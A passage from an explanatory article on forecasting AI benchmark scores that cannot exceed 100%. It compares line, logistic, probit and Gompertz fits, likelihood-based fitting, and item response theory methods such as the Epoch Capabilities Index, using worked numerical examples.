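# Choosing a curve to extrapolate AI benchmark scores that cannot exceed 100%

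## Why is a score capped at 100% hard to extrapolate?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most report a *success rate*, the share of the tasks that a model solves, which lies between 0% and 100%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is typical. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code, but it submits one answer per problem and gets 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The main set has 295 problems, ten of them public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the other 285. A model that solves 114 of those has a success rate of 40%.

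Forecasters plot many models' scores on the same benchmark against release date or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), draw a curve through the points and extend it past the last one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Its target benchmarks cover bug fixing in real software (SWE-Bench Verified), hacking exercises (Cybench) and AI research engineering (RE-Bench). The curve includes only frontier models. A model is on the frontier only if no other model with a smaller input, such as an earlier release date, has a higher score, so weak new models don't affect the curve.

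People want these forecasts partly for ordinary planning. For instance, Epoch AI's report on what AI might look like in 2030 projected FrontierMath scores. Safety policy is a more pressing reason. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer wants to know how far off such a threshold is. By late 2026, leading companies were also discussing thresholds for development itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that each company adopt common limits based on measurements of its models, and hold back from crossing a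 limit until it can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Anyone working under such a limit will want to estimate when the next model will reach it.

### Ceiling, floor and saturation

The *ceiling* and the *floor* of a benchmark are the highest and lowest scores that models can get on it. These are nominally 100% and 0%, but the practical range is often narrower. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about 25% of the answers right, so the floor is 25%. Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling, because a model that gives the right answer loses the point when the key is wrong.

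Forecasters rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised the benchmark to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of those errors may not have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, so the old ceiling was not necessarily 58%, but it may well have been lower than the 90% implied by the conservative assumption. A curve that levels off at the wrong ceiling will mispredict scores near the ceiling.

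Even a perfectly marked benchmark loses information at both ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Scores can rank models only between those extremes, and models now improve so fast that they pass through that range quickly. A single benchmark may therefore provide only two years of usable points to a forecaster who wants a ten-year trend.

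A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores cluster far below the ceiling, say at 30%, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again later. The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, including about 43% of those released in the previous two years. However, its index measures how tightly the five best scores cluster and uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so some stagnated benchmarks can also score high on it. The 29 are best read as benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, whether or not those models have mastered the tasks.

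Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark lasts one to three years. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gives a shorter range of months for most benchmarks and a year or two for really good ones. Sources can also disagree about when a particular benchmark became saturated. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, appeared at the end of 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says on the podcast that models only really saturated it in the winter of 2025, two years later. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, describes GPQA as going from extremely challenging in early 2024 to saturated barely a year later. The two probably differ on how close to the ceiling scores must be to count as saturated. The post's main concern is safety, since a low score on a hard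 test is some evidence that a model lacks a skill, and a saturated test can no longer provide that evidence.

### Odds and logits

Percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale, because equal gains in points can take very unequal improvements. The usual remedy goes through odds. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a success rate of 50% has odds of 1, and one with 88% has odds of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds:

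logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate as a fraction. The logit is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it, and it has no upper or lower limit. Raising it by one multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever the model started.

| Logit | Odds of success | Success rate | Gain on the row above | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | | 500 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 points | 269 |
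| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 points | 119 |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 points | 47 |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 3 points | 18 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 1 point | 7 |

Going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% are each a gain of about one logit, but the first adds 23 points and the second adds 7. Someone might treat the two gains as comparable because the first eliminates just under half of the model's remaining mistakes and the second eliminates just over half. Gains in points are also small near 0%, where one logit takes a model from about 5% to 12%.

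*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it already has, includes the logit among several rescalings because it spreads out scores that pile up near the ceiling on easy benchmarks and near the floor on hard ones. The study first has to move scores slightly away from 0% and 100%, where the logit is infinite.

The logit is infinite at 100%, and close to 100% it is very sensitive to small changes in the score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, solving one more task raises the logit by 0.04 if the model was at 50%, and by 0.70 if it was at 98%. A lucky answer or a mistake in the answer key therefore changes the logit more than seventeen times as much at 98% as at 50%. Converting scores to logits removes the cap but doesn't add any information that the benchmark failed to collect.

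The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates how much less precisely a benchmark measures ability as scores approach 100%. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of model ability, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI set the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150. In the post's worked example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a model's ability to within plus or minus 0.75 points. At a score of 95%, the margin is plus or minus 4 points, a fifth of the distance between those two models. The calculation assumes that scores scatter equally at every level. The post acknowledges that they scatter less near the ends, so the 4-point margin is probably too large, but it is hard to dispute that precision falls near the ceiling.

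### The curve supplies what the data cannot

A *functional form* is the type of curve that a forecaster assumes links a score, or an ability, to time or computing power. Two examples are a straight line and the *logistic curve*, which is S-shaped and rises slowly near the floor, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the ceiling. A score follows a logistic curve when its logit rises in a straight line.

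Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50% one January and 73% the next. A straight line adds 23 points a year, so it gives 96% for the third January and an impossible 119% for the fourth. A logistic curve adds one logit a year and gives 88% and then 95%. Both curves pass through both observations, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The line reaches 90% about nine months after the second January, while the logistic curve takes a little over fourteen months. The gap is much wider for 99%, which the line reaches in under fourteen months and the logistic curve in more than three and a half years.

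Real forecasts use more than two data points, and the extra points help rule out some curves. But the choice of curve matters most beyond the last observation, where there are no points. A safety threshold may well lie there, since forecasters don't need to predict a level that models have already reached.

### Score, ability and the pace of progress

Predicting a model's score on a benchmark is different from judging how able the model is or whether AI progress will slow, because only the score is capped at 100%. People often confuse these three questions when they see scores flatten out and conclude that AI is levelling off.

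The figures that Epoch AI publishes alongside its index show how poorly a benchmark score can track ability. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set modelled on a competition for strong secondary-school students. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. Someone who followed only GSM8K over those two and a half years could have seen at most 8 more points of improvement, and might have concluded that progress in mathematics had stalled.

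*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from 2026, argues that scores that slow down because they cannot exceed 100% don't prove that AI progress is stalling. It also warns that a better unit doesn't turn scores into a direct measure of ability. Nobody would conclude that a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4. Converting scores to logits doesn't solve this problem. The steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal in logits because each multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Treating them as equal steps in mathematical ability is an assumption that the scores alone cannot confirm.

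Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores can't show how fast ability is changing. Models might be improving faster than before, or they might have stopped improving for reasons unrelated to the cap. Evidence about the pace of progress has to come from measures that still have room to move. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a measure of error instead of a success rate. It tracks how badly OpenAI's models, before any further training, predict the next piece of text in a sample of the company's own code. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is one company's record on one dataset, and equal drops in error may not bring equal gains in ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a speed-up on three other measures, but those lean heavily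 towards programming and mathematics, where training is easier because software can check answers automatically. The speed-up may be smaller elsewhere. Neither result looks like a general slowdown, even though both cover years in which one benchmark after another went flat.

### Three ways to extend the trend

Forecasters have three main ways of dealing with the cap. The first is to fit a straight line to the raw scores, which ignores the cap and assumes that each year, or each tenfold increase in training compute, adds the same number of percentage points. The second is to fit a logistic curve to the raw scores, which assumes that each year or tenfold increase adds the same number of logits (log-odds), so the forecast flattens as it nears 100% and never exceeds it. The third is to extrapolate estimated ability instead of raw scores. Forecasters use item response theory, a family of statistical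 models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together, to place AI models on a scale with no maximum. They extend the trend on that scale, then convert the projected ability into an expected score on the benchmark of interest.

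## How do straight-line and logistic fits to raw scores differ?

If y is the success rate as a fraction and t is the time in years, the equation of a straight line is

y = a + bt

where a is the score in year 0 and b is the yearly gain. Clipping the line gets rid of impossible scores by replacing any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0:

y = min(1, max(0, a + bt))

A straight line clipped at 100% rises at a constant rate until it reaches 100%, then stays flat. Ho and colleagues treat the S-curve as a smoother version of this clipped line. They assume that a score rises roughly linearly with a model's ability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and they expect the score to level off gradually at both ends.

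The logistic curve is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

which is another way of writing logit(y) = a + bt. Here b is the yearly gain in logits, so the odds of success multiply by exp(b) each year.

### A worked example

Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark of 100 tasks is 12% in year 0, 27% in year 1 and 50% in year 2. A forecaster working in year 1 has only the first two scores. The line through them rises 15 points a year and reaches 90% in year 5.2. The logistic curve through them rises about one logit a year and reaches 90% in year 4.2. People often think of the S-curve as the cautious choice, but here it gives the earlier date by a full year. For year 2, the line predicts 42% and the logistic curve predicts 50%, which is the actual score. (This is no evidence for logistic curves in general, since the example uses scores that lie almost exactly on one.)

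The forecaster then refits both curves to all three scores. The line now rises 19 points a year, and both curves reach 90% near year 4.2, but only because they happen to cross just below 90%. The line reaches 99% at year 4.65 and an impossible 106% at year 5, while the logistic curve doesn't reach 99% until year 6.6.

Straight-line and logistic fits differ because a logistic curve's steepness changes with the score. At a success rate of p, the curve rises by b × p × (1 − p) a year, where b is its slope in logits per year. If b is 1, that is about 11 points a year at 12%, 20 at 27%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. A line fitted to low scores tends to reach higher scores later than the logistic curve, because its slope is set while yearly gains are still growing. If the line is fitted to middling scores, where the curve is steepest, it tends to reach scores near the ceiling too early because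 it doesn't slow down as the curve does. A line through the 27% and 50% scores reaches 90% in year 3.7, half a year before the logistic curve.

All of this assumes that the logit rises steadily. If the rise speeds up or slows down, the logistic curve will be wrong too, and the straight line could be closer by luck.

### Guessing floors and lower ceilings

Two more parameters let the curve start above 0% and level off below 100%:

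y = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here c is the guessing floor and d is the ceiling. Setting c to 0 and d to 1 gives the ordinary logistic curve. Now ln((y − c) / (d − y)), rather than the plain logit, rises in a straight line.

For several benchmarks, *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses the version with a ceiling of 100% and a floor. For HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it also fits a curve to the raw scores against the logarithm of training compute instead of time, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling estimated from the data. The two approaches give similar results.

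Ignoring the floor, the score a model would get by guessing, can distort a trend badly. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest. It will score 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is 40%. The plain logit of its score is −0.4, but the logit of what it knows is −1.4. A forecaster who uses the plain logit starts the trend too high and makes it too shallow. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, correct for this by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing the result by one minus the guessing rate. They estimated the guessing rate by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, rather than assuming it was one over the number of options.

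The ceiling matters most for high scores. If the example benchmark had enough bad answer keys to cap scores at 95%, a logistic curve fitted to the same three scores would reach 90% in year 4.7 instead of 4.2, and no model would ever reach 99%. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data carry little information about where an S-curve levels off, so forecasters usually have to assume a ceiling or get one from an audit of the answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumes a ceiling of 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, whose scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench it uses 1.67, the average of the best results that the benchmark's creators thought achievable on each task.

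### Other S-curves

The logistic curve has close relatives. The probit curve is

y = Φ(a + bt)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame list the values: 50% at 0, 84% at 1, 97.7% at 2 and 99.87% at 3. The notes also point out that probit and logistic models tend to make very similar predictions. That holds well in the middle of the scale, but the probit curve has thinner tails, meaning that it closes the last gap to 0% or 100% faster.

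The Gompertz curve is

y = d × exp(−α × exp(−βt))

and it is lopsided. It leaves the floor abruptly, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, and then approaches the ceiling slowly. The scaling law that Krajewski and colleagues propose is a Gompertz curve under another name. It makes the negative logarithm of accuracy shrink as a power of training compute, which is the same equation with the logarithm of compute as t and a ceiling of 1. They chose it because it can bend in both directions, as their data did, and because log accuracy plotted against compute looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

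The table shows what happens when each curve is fitted to the same three scores.

| Curve fitted to 12%, 27% and 50% | Year 3 | Year 4 | Reaches 90% in year | Reaches 99% in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 68% | 87% | 4.2 | 4.65 |
| Probit | 72% | 88% | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Logistic | 73% | 88% | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Logistic with a 95% ceiling | 72% | 85% | 4.7 | never |
| Gompertz | 67% | 79% | 5.4 | 9.6 |

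Each of these curves passes within 3 points of all three scores. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone moves scores like these by 3 to 5 points, so the forecaster has no statistical grounds for choosing among the curves. Yet the first curve to reach 99% does so in year 4.65, and at least one never reaches it.

The choice is often almost as unclear with real scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, then ranked the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The line ranked best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The logistic curve ranked best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The Gompertz curve ranked best on HumanEval, a programming test,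 although the fitted curve levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score.

Most of these wins are narrow. The line and the S-curves differ clearly in fit on only two benchmarks. The line is ahead by at least 7.5 AIC points on MATH and behind by about 13 on GPQA Diamond. The logistic and Gompertz curves are never more than 1.3 points apart, which analysts usually treat as negligible. Even the larger gaps deserve some caution, because each benchmark has only seven to ten record scores.

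### What counts as the best fit

After choosing a curve, a forecaster still has to choose how to measure its distance from the data. The simplest way is *least squares on scores*, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared gaps, in percentage points, between the curve and the scores. It gives every score equal weight, whether the score is high or low. Ho and colleagues fit their S-curves this way, with a small penalty that discourages extreme parameter values.

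Another way is *least squares on logits*. The forecaster converts each score to a logit and fits a straight line to the results, which any spreadsheet can do. The trouble is that logits near the ends are much noisier than those in the middle. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate p on n independent tasks as sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks, that is 5 points at 50% and 1.4 points at 98%. But a small change in the score changes the logit by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

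standard error of the logit ≈ 1 / sqrt(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score in logits is 0.2 at 50% and 0.7 at 98%. The standard error grows in logits near the ceiling, even though it shrinks in percentage points. Unweighted least squares on logits gives a 98% score the same weight as a 50% score, despite its larger standard error.

Scores of exactly 0% and 100% are worse still, because their odds, 0 and 1/0, have no finite logarithm. In *The arcsine is asinine*, a paper on how ecologists analyse proportions, Warton and Hui (2011) suggest adding a small number to the top and bottom of the odds, but warn that the slope may depend on the number chosen. Similarly, a forecaster who replaces a perfect score with 99.5% gets a logit of 5.3, while one who uses 99.9% gets 6.9. In the worked example, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

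For results of the form "k tasks solved out of n", Warton and Hui recommend logistic regression, which fits by *binomial likelihood*. It picks the curve under which the observed numbers of successes and failures would have been most probable. If the curve gives a success rate p for a model, that model contributes

k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

and the method maximises the sum over all models. This avoids the infinite logits, because a perfect score simply contributes n × ln(p). It also gives noisy logits less influence: with equal numbers of tasks, a score near 98% gets about a thirteenth of the weight of one near 50%.

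The method used to fit the logistic curve can change the forecast date. Suppose we add one more score to the example, 98% in year 5, when the curve had predicted 95%. Refitting the curve by least squares on logits gives year 5.7 as the date when scores reach 99%. Binomial likelihood gives year 6.0, and least squares on raw scores gives year 6.3. Least squares on logits is also the most sensitive to small changes in the new score. If the model had solved one more task and scored 99%, that method would have given year 5.1.

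### Where the standard error is too small

Binomial likelihood is the natural default, but it assumes that scores differ from the curve only by chance. Two models released in the same month can differ in size, training data and much else, so real scores scatter more widely than the binomial model predicts. Ignoring this extra scatter, called overdispersion, makes a forecast look more certain than it is. In one of Warton and Hui's examples, on how often fish have empty stomachs, a standard measure of scatter was about twenty times the value expected under the binomial model. They address this by giving each observation its own random offset from the curve.

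Tasks may also come in groups. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times larger after allowing for the grouping. A forecaster who treats 9,000 such questions as independent will therefore be far too confident in the score.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated data that the standard error formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. With 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. At 98 correct out of 100, the usual 95% interval extends to 100.7%. At 100 out of 100, it has zero width, as if the model could never fail. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 96% to 100% for a perfect score on 100 tasks.

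A few surprising failures can also bend the whole curve when it is fitted by maximizing likelihood. METR (2026) examined this problem in its work on time horizons. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks near 100%, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 0.7 if the curve had given 50%. Maximizing the likelihood therefore flattens the whole curve, because a flatter curve makes these penalties smaller.

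METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the top-performing model in its evaluations at the time, by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now be steeper. Possible fixes include a ceiling of 99.5% instead of 100%, a curve with thicker tails, and least squares on success rates. Across the reasonable methods METR tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Forecasters fitting scores over time can expect similar problems if strong models still fail a few easy tasks.

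### Fitting only the record-setters

Many forecasts use only models that set a record when they came out. Pimpale and colleagues defend this by arguing that the best available model determines what AI can automate, and that frontier models are the most likely to bring new risks. Fitting every model would instead show the trend for the typical release.

But record scores are partly due to luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard. They repeatedly draw random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on each subset, and measure how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the excess down to allow for the smaller number of tasks in the subsets. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated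 inflation was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

If luck inflated every record equally in logits, a logistic fit would have the right slope but give dates slightly too early. An inflation of 0.9 points at 79% is about 0.05 logits, or three weeks of progress at one logit a year. Luck matters more when it is uneven. In the worked example, if the year 2 score were 53% instead of 50%, the logistic date for 99% would move from year 6.6 to 6.3. A lucky early record has the opposite effect, because it raises the start of the trend and excludes later models that are better but score slightly lower, which makes the fitted slope too shallow. Luck also changes scores by more logits near the ceiling, where the sampling error in logits is larger.

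Records can also mix progress in models with progress in the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The gap is 1.2 logits, which is more than a year of progress in the worked example. They make separate forecasts for simple and heavily optimised setups because rapid improvement in tools could otherwise be mistaken for improvement in models.

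### When a plain line will do

Over a short range of mid-range scores, the choice of curve hardly matters. von Hippel (2015), in *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, notes that the logit is almost linear in the probability between 20% and 80%, so the two models fit about equally well. He prefers the straight line there because people understand percentage points far better than log-odds. Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, argues for the logistic model in general but doesn't dispute this point.

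A straight line approximates the middle of a logistic curve very well. If the two meet at 20% and 80%, they are never more than 1.7 points apart in between, which is well below the sampling error on a benchmark of 100 tasks. A benchmark whose score rises by one logit a year takes nearly three years to cross that range. A forecaster who fits a line also doesn't have to guess the ceiling.

But von Hippel is writing about fitting data, and a forecaster needs both the observed scores and the score being predicted to fall inside the range. Extended upwards, the same line reaches 100% when the logistic curve is only at 91%. The University of Limerick's *Logit vs LPM with differing ranges of observation of X* finds that logistic and probit models do better than a line once the data extend to higher values, whether the true relationship flattens smoothly or hits a hard limit. Warton and Hui give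 an example from the bottom of the scale, where a line fitted to the share of leaf area that plants lose predicted a loss of −1.3% for fast-growing leaves, while the logit version predicted 0.76%.

A straight line is therefore a defensible way to estimate whether a benchmark score now at 45% will pass 60% within the year, but a poor way to estimate when it will pass 95%.

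## How does item response theory turn scores into an ability trend?

Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, but *item response theory* (IRT) can combine results from many of them on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. When it is applied to AI, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks, or sometimes whole benchmarks, are the exam questions.

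### The two-parameter model

The standard equation is

P(correct) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

The left side is the probability that model i solves task j. On the right, θ_i (theta) is the model's *ability*, b_j is the task's *difficulty*, and a_j is the task's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), is the *link function*, the assumed curve that converts ability minus difficulty into a probability of success.

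A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability raises the log-odds of success by a_j, the task's discrimination. With a discrimination of 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, it succeeds 98% of the time, and a model two units below succeeds only 2% of the time. A highly discriminating task therefore separates models just above its difficulty from those just below, but does little to rank models that are all far above it or all far below it.

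If a model can guess the answer, a third parameter, c_j, sets the floor:

P(correct) = c_j + (1 − c_j) × σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

For a question with four options, c_j is about 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly about 62.5% of the time.

### Steady progress on two benchmarks

The same equation works for a benchmark's average score. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a discrimination of 1. The best available model's ability starts at 2 and rises by one unit a year.

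| Ability of the best model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Ability rises steadily throughout, but as it goes from 2 to 4, the easy benchmark gains 7 points one year and 3 the next, which looks like a slowdown. The hard benchmark gains 23 points in each of those years and shows no slowdown, though it also flattens once ability passes 4.

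### From a table of scores to a forecast

Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so the forecaster has to estimate them from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are usually empty, because old models were never run on the new benchmarks and developers stop running new models on the old ones. The gaps are fine as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks to link the columns together.

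For example, suppose model A took only the easy benchmark above and scored 88%, while model C took only the hard one and scored 73%. Model B took both and scored 95% and 50%. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, B's two scores are 3 logits apart, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one. A's ability is one unit below B's and C's is one unit above, so C is two units more able than A, even though they never took the same test.

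Real scores are noisy and discriminations differ, so software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, searching for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones.

The scores can't determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them and halving every discrimination. The forecaster has to set both by convention, for instance by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

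The next step is to plot the abilities of frontier models against their release dates and fit a trend, usually a straight line. The last step is to put the projected ability into the equation with the difficulty and discrimination of a chosen benchmark. In the example, a projected ability of 5 gives an expected score of 88% on the hard benchmark.

If ability rises by r units a year, the logit of the score on benchmark j rises by a_j × r a year, so this forecast has the same logistic shape as the fit to raw scores in the previous section. However, a logistic fit to one benchmark estimates its slope from the record scores on that benchmark alone. IRT uses all the benchmarks to estimate how fast ability rises, and it estimates a benchmark's discrimination, a_j, from every model tested on the benchmark, including weak ones. This helps most with a new benchmark, which may have only two or three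 record scores but results from dozens of models of varying strength.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI grew out of this approach. Ho and colleagues write the equation as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which plays the part of discrimination. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells in the full table. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to link the benchmarks.

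The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them by least squares on the scores, with a penalty on large parameter values. Without the penalty, a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite ability estimate, because raising the estimate would always improve the fit slightly.

Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. They still have to estimate 253 parameters, about one for every five scores.

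Textbook IRT uses pass or fail results on single questions, but this model uses each benchmark's average score. For MMLU, that means one number per AI model instead of about 16,000 answers. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted a wide range of benchmarks, and many have no other published results. Using averages makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the underlying answers. The slope also means something different for a benchmark than for a question. It mainly reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, since AI models gain points slowly over a long range of ability when a benchmark has both very easy and very hard tasks.

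The current index keeps the equation but uses more data and a different fitting method. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing gives 0 and the highest achievable score gives 1. It estimates a 43% error rate in the old version of FrontierMath's main set, which makes the highest achievable score 57%, so a score of 27% enters the fit as 47%. If the true ceiling was higher than 57%, this correction raises scores too much.

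Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter as well as an average. The fit assumes that scores scatter most around 50% and less near 0% and 100%. The scatter at an expected score of 97% is about a third of what it is at 50%, so a 2-point miss affects the fit more near the ceiling. Epoch AI also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, which excludes models whose results all lie near the floor or the ceiling. It then converts the fitted results to ECI points.

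WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Because of this difference in slope, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the models that had the highest ability when they came out. Its September 2026 fit for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the line to the end of 2026 gives an ability of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Epoch AI gets the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of individual models around it. The table converts these abilities,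 and two lower ones for comparison, into expected scores.

| Ability (ECI) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 (low end for late 2026) | 84% | 98.7% |
| 170 (central value) | 88% | 99.4% |
| 176 (high end) | 92% | 99.8% |

The forecast interval covers 8 points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. Both ranges are too narrow as forecasts of an actual model's score because they don't include the uncertainty in each benchmark's difficulty and slope, or the variation from some models doing better or worse on a benchmark than their ability predicts. The forecaster also has to undo any rescaling. If a benchmark's real ceiling is 57%, an expected 90% on the rescaled benchmark means a reported score of about 51%.

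### S-curve or clipped line?

Ho and colleagues checked whether their data supported the S-curve by refitting their model with a clipped line as the link function. They compared the two versions by tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each to nine tenths of the scores and predicting the rest. The R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained, was 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

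The Akaike information criterion instead favours the S-curve by 18 points. But both versions have 253 parameters, so the gap reflects only a slightly closer fit to the full data, with about 1% less squared error. Overall, the data give little reason to prefer either curve.

As with fits to raw scores, the choice of link function matters mainly near the ceiling. If a clipped line and a logistic curve meet at 20% and 80%, the line reaches 99% at an ability about 2.3 logits lower. That gap is 11 ECI points on ARC-AGI, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 29 points on WeirdML. A forecaster who switches from scores to abilities therefore still has to choose a curve to convert ability into a score.

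This kind of cross-validation can't settle the matter either, because it tests how well an equation fills gaps in existing results, not how well it forecasts scores for models more capable than any in the data.

### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

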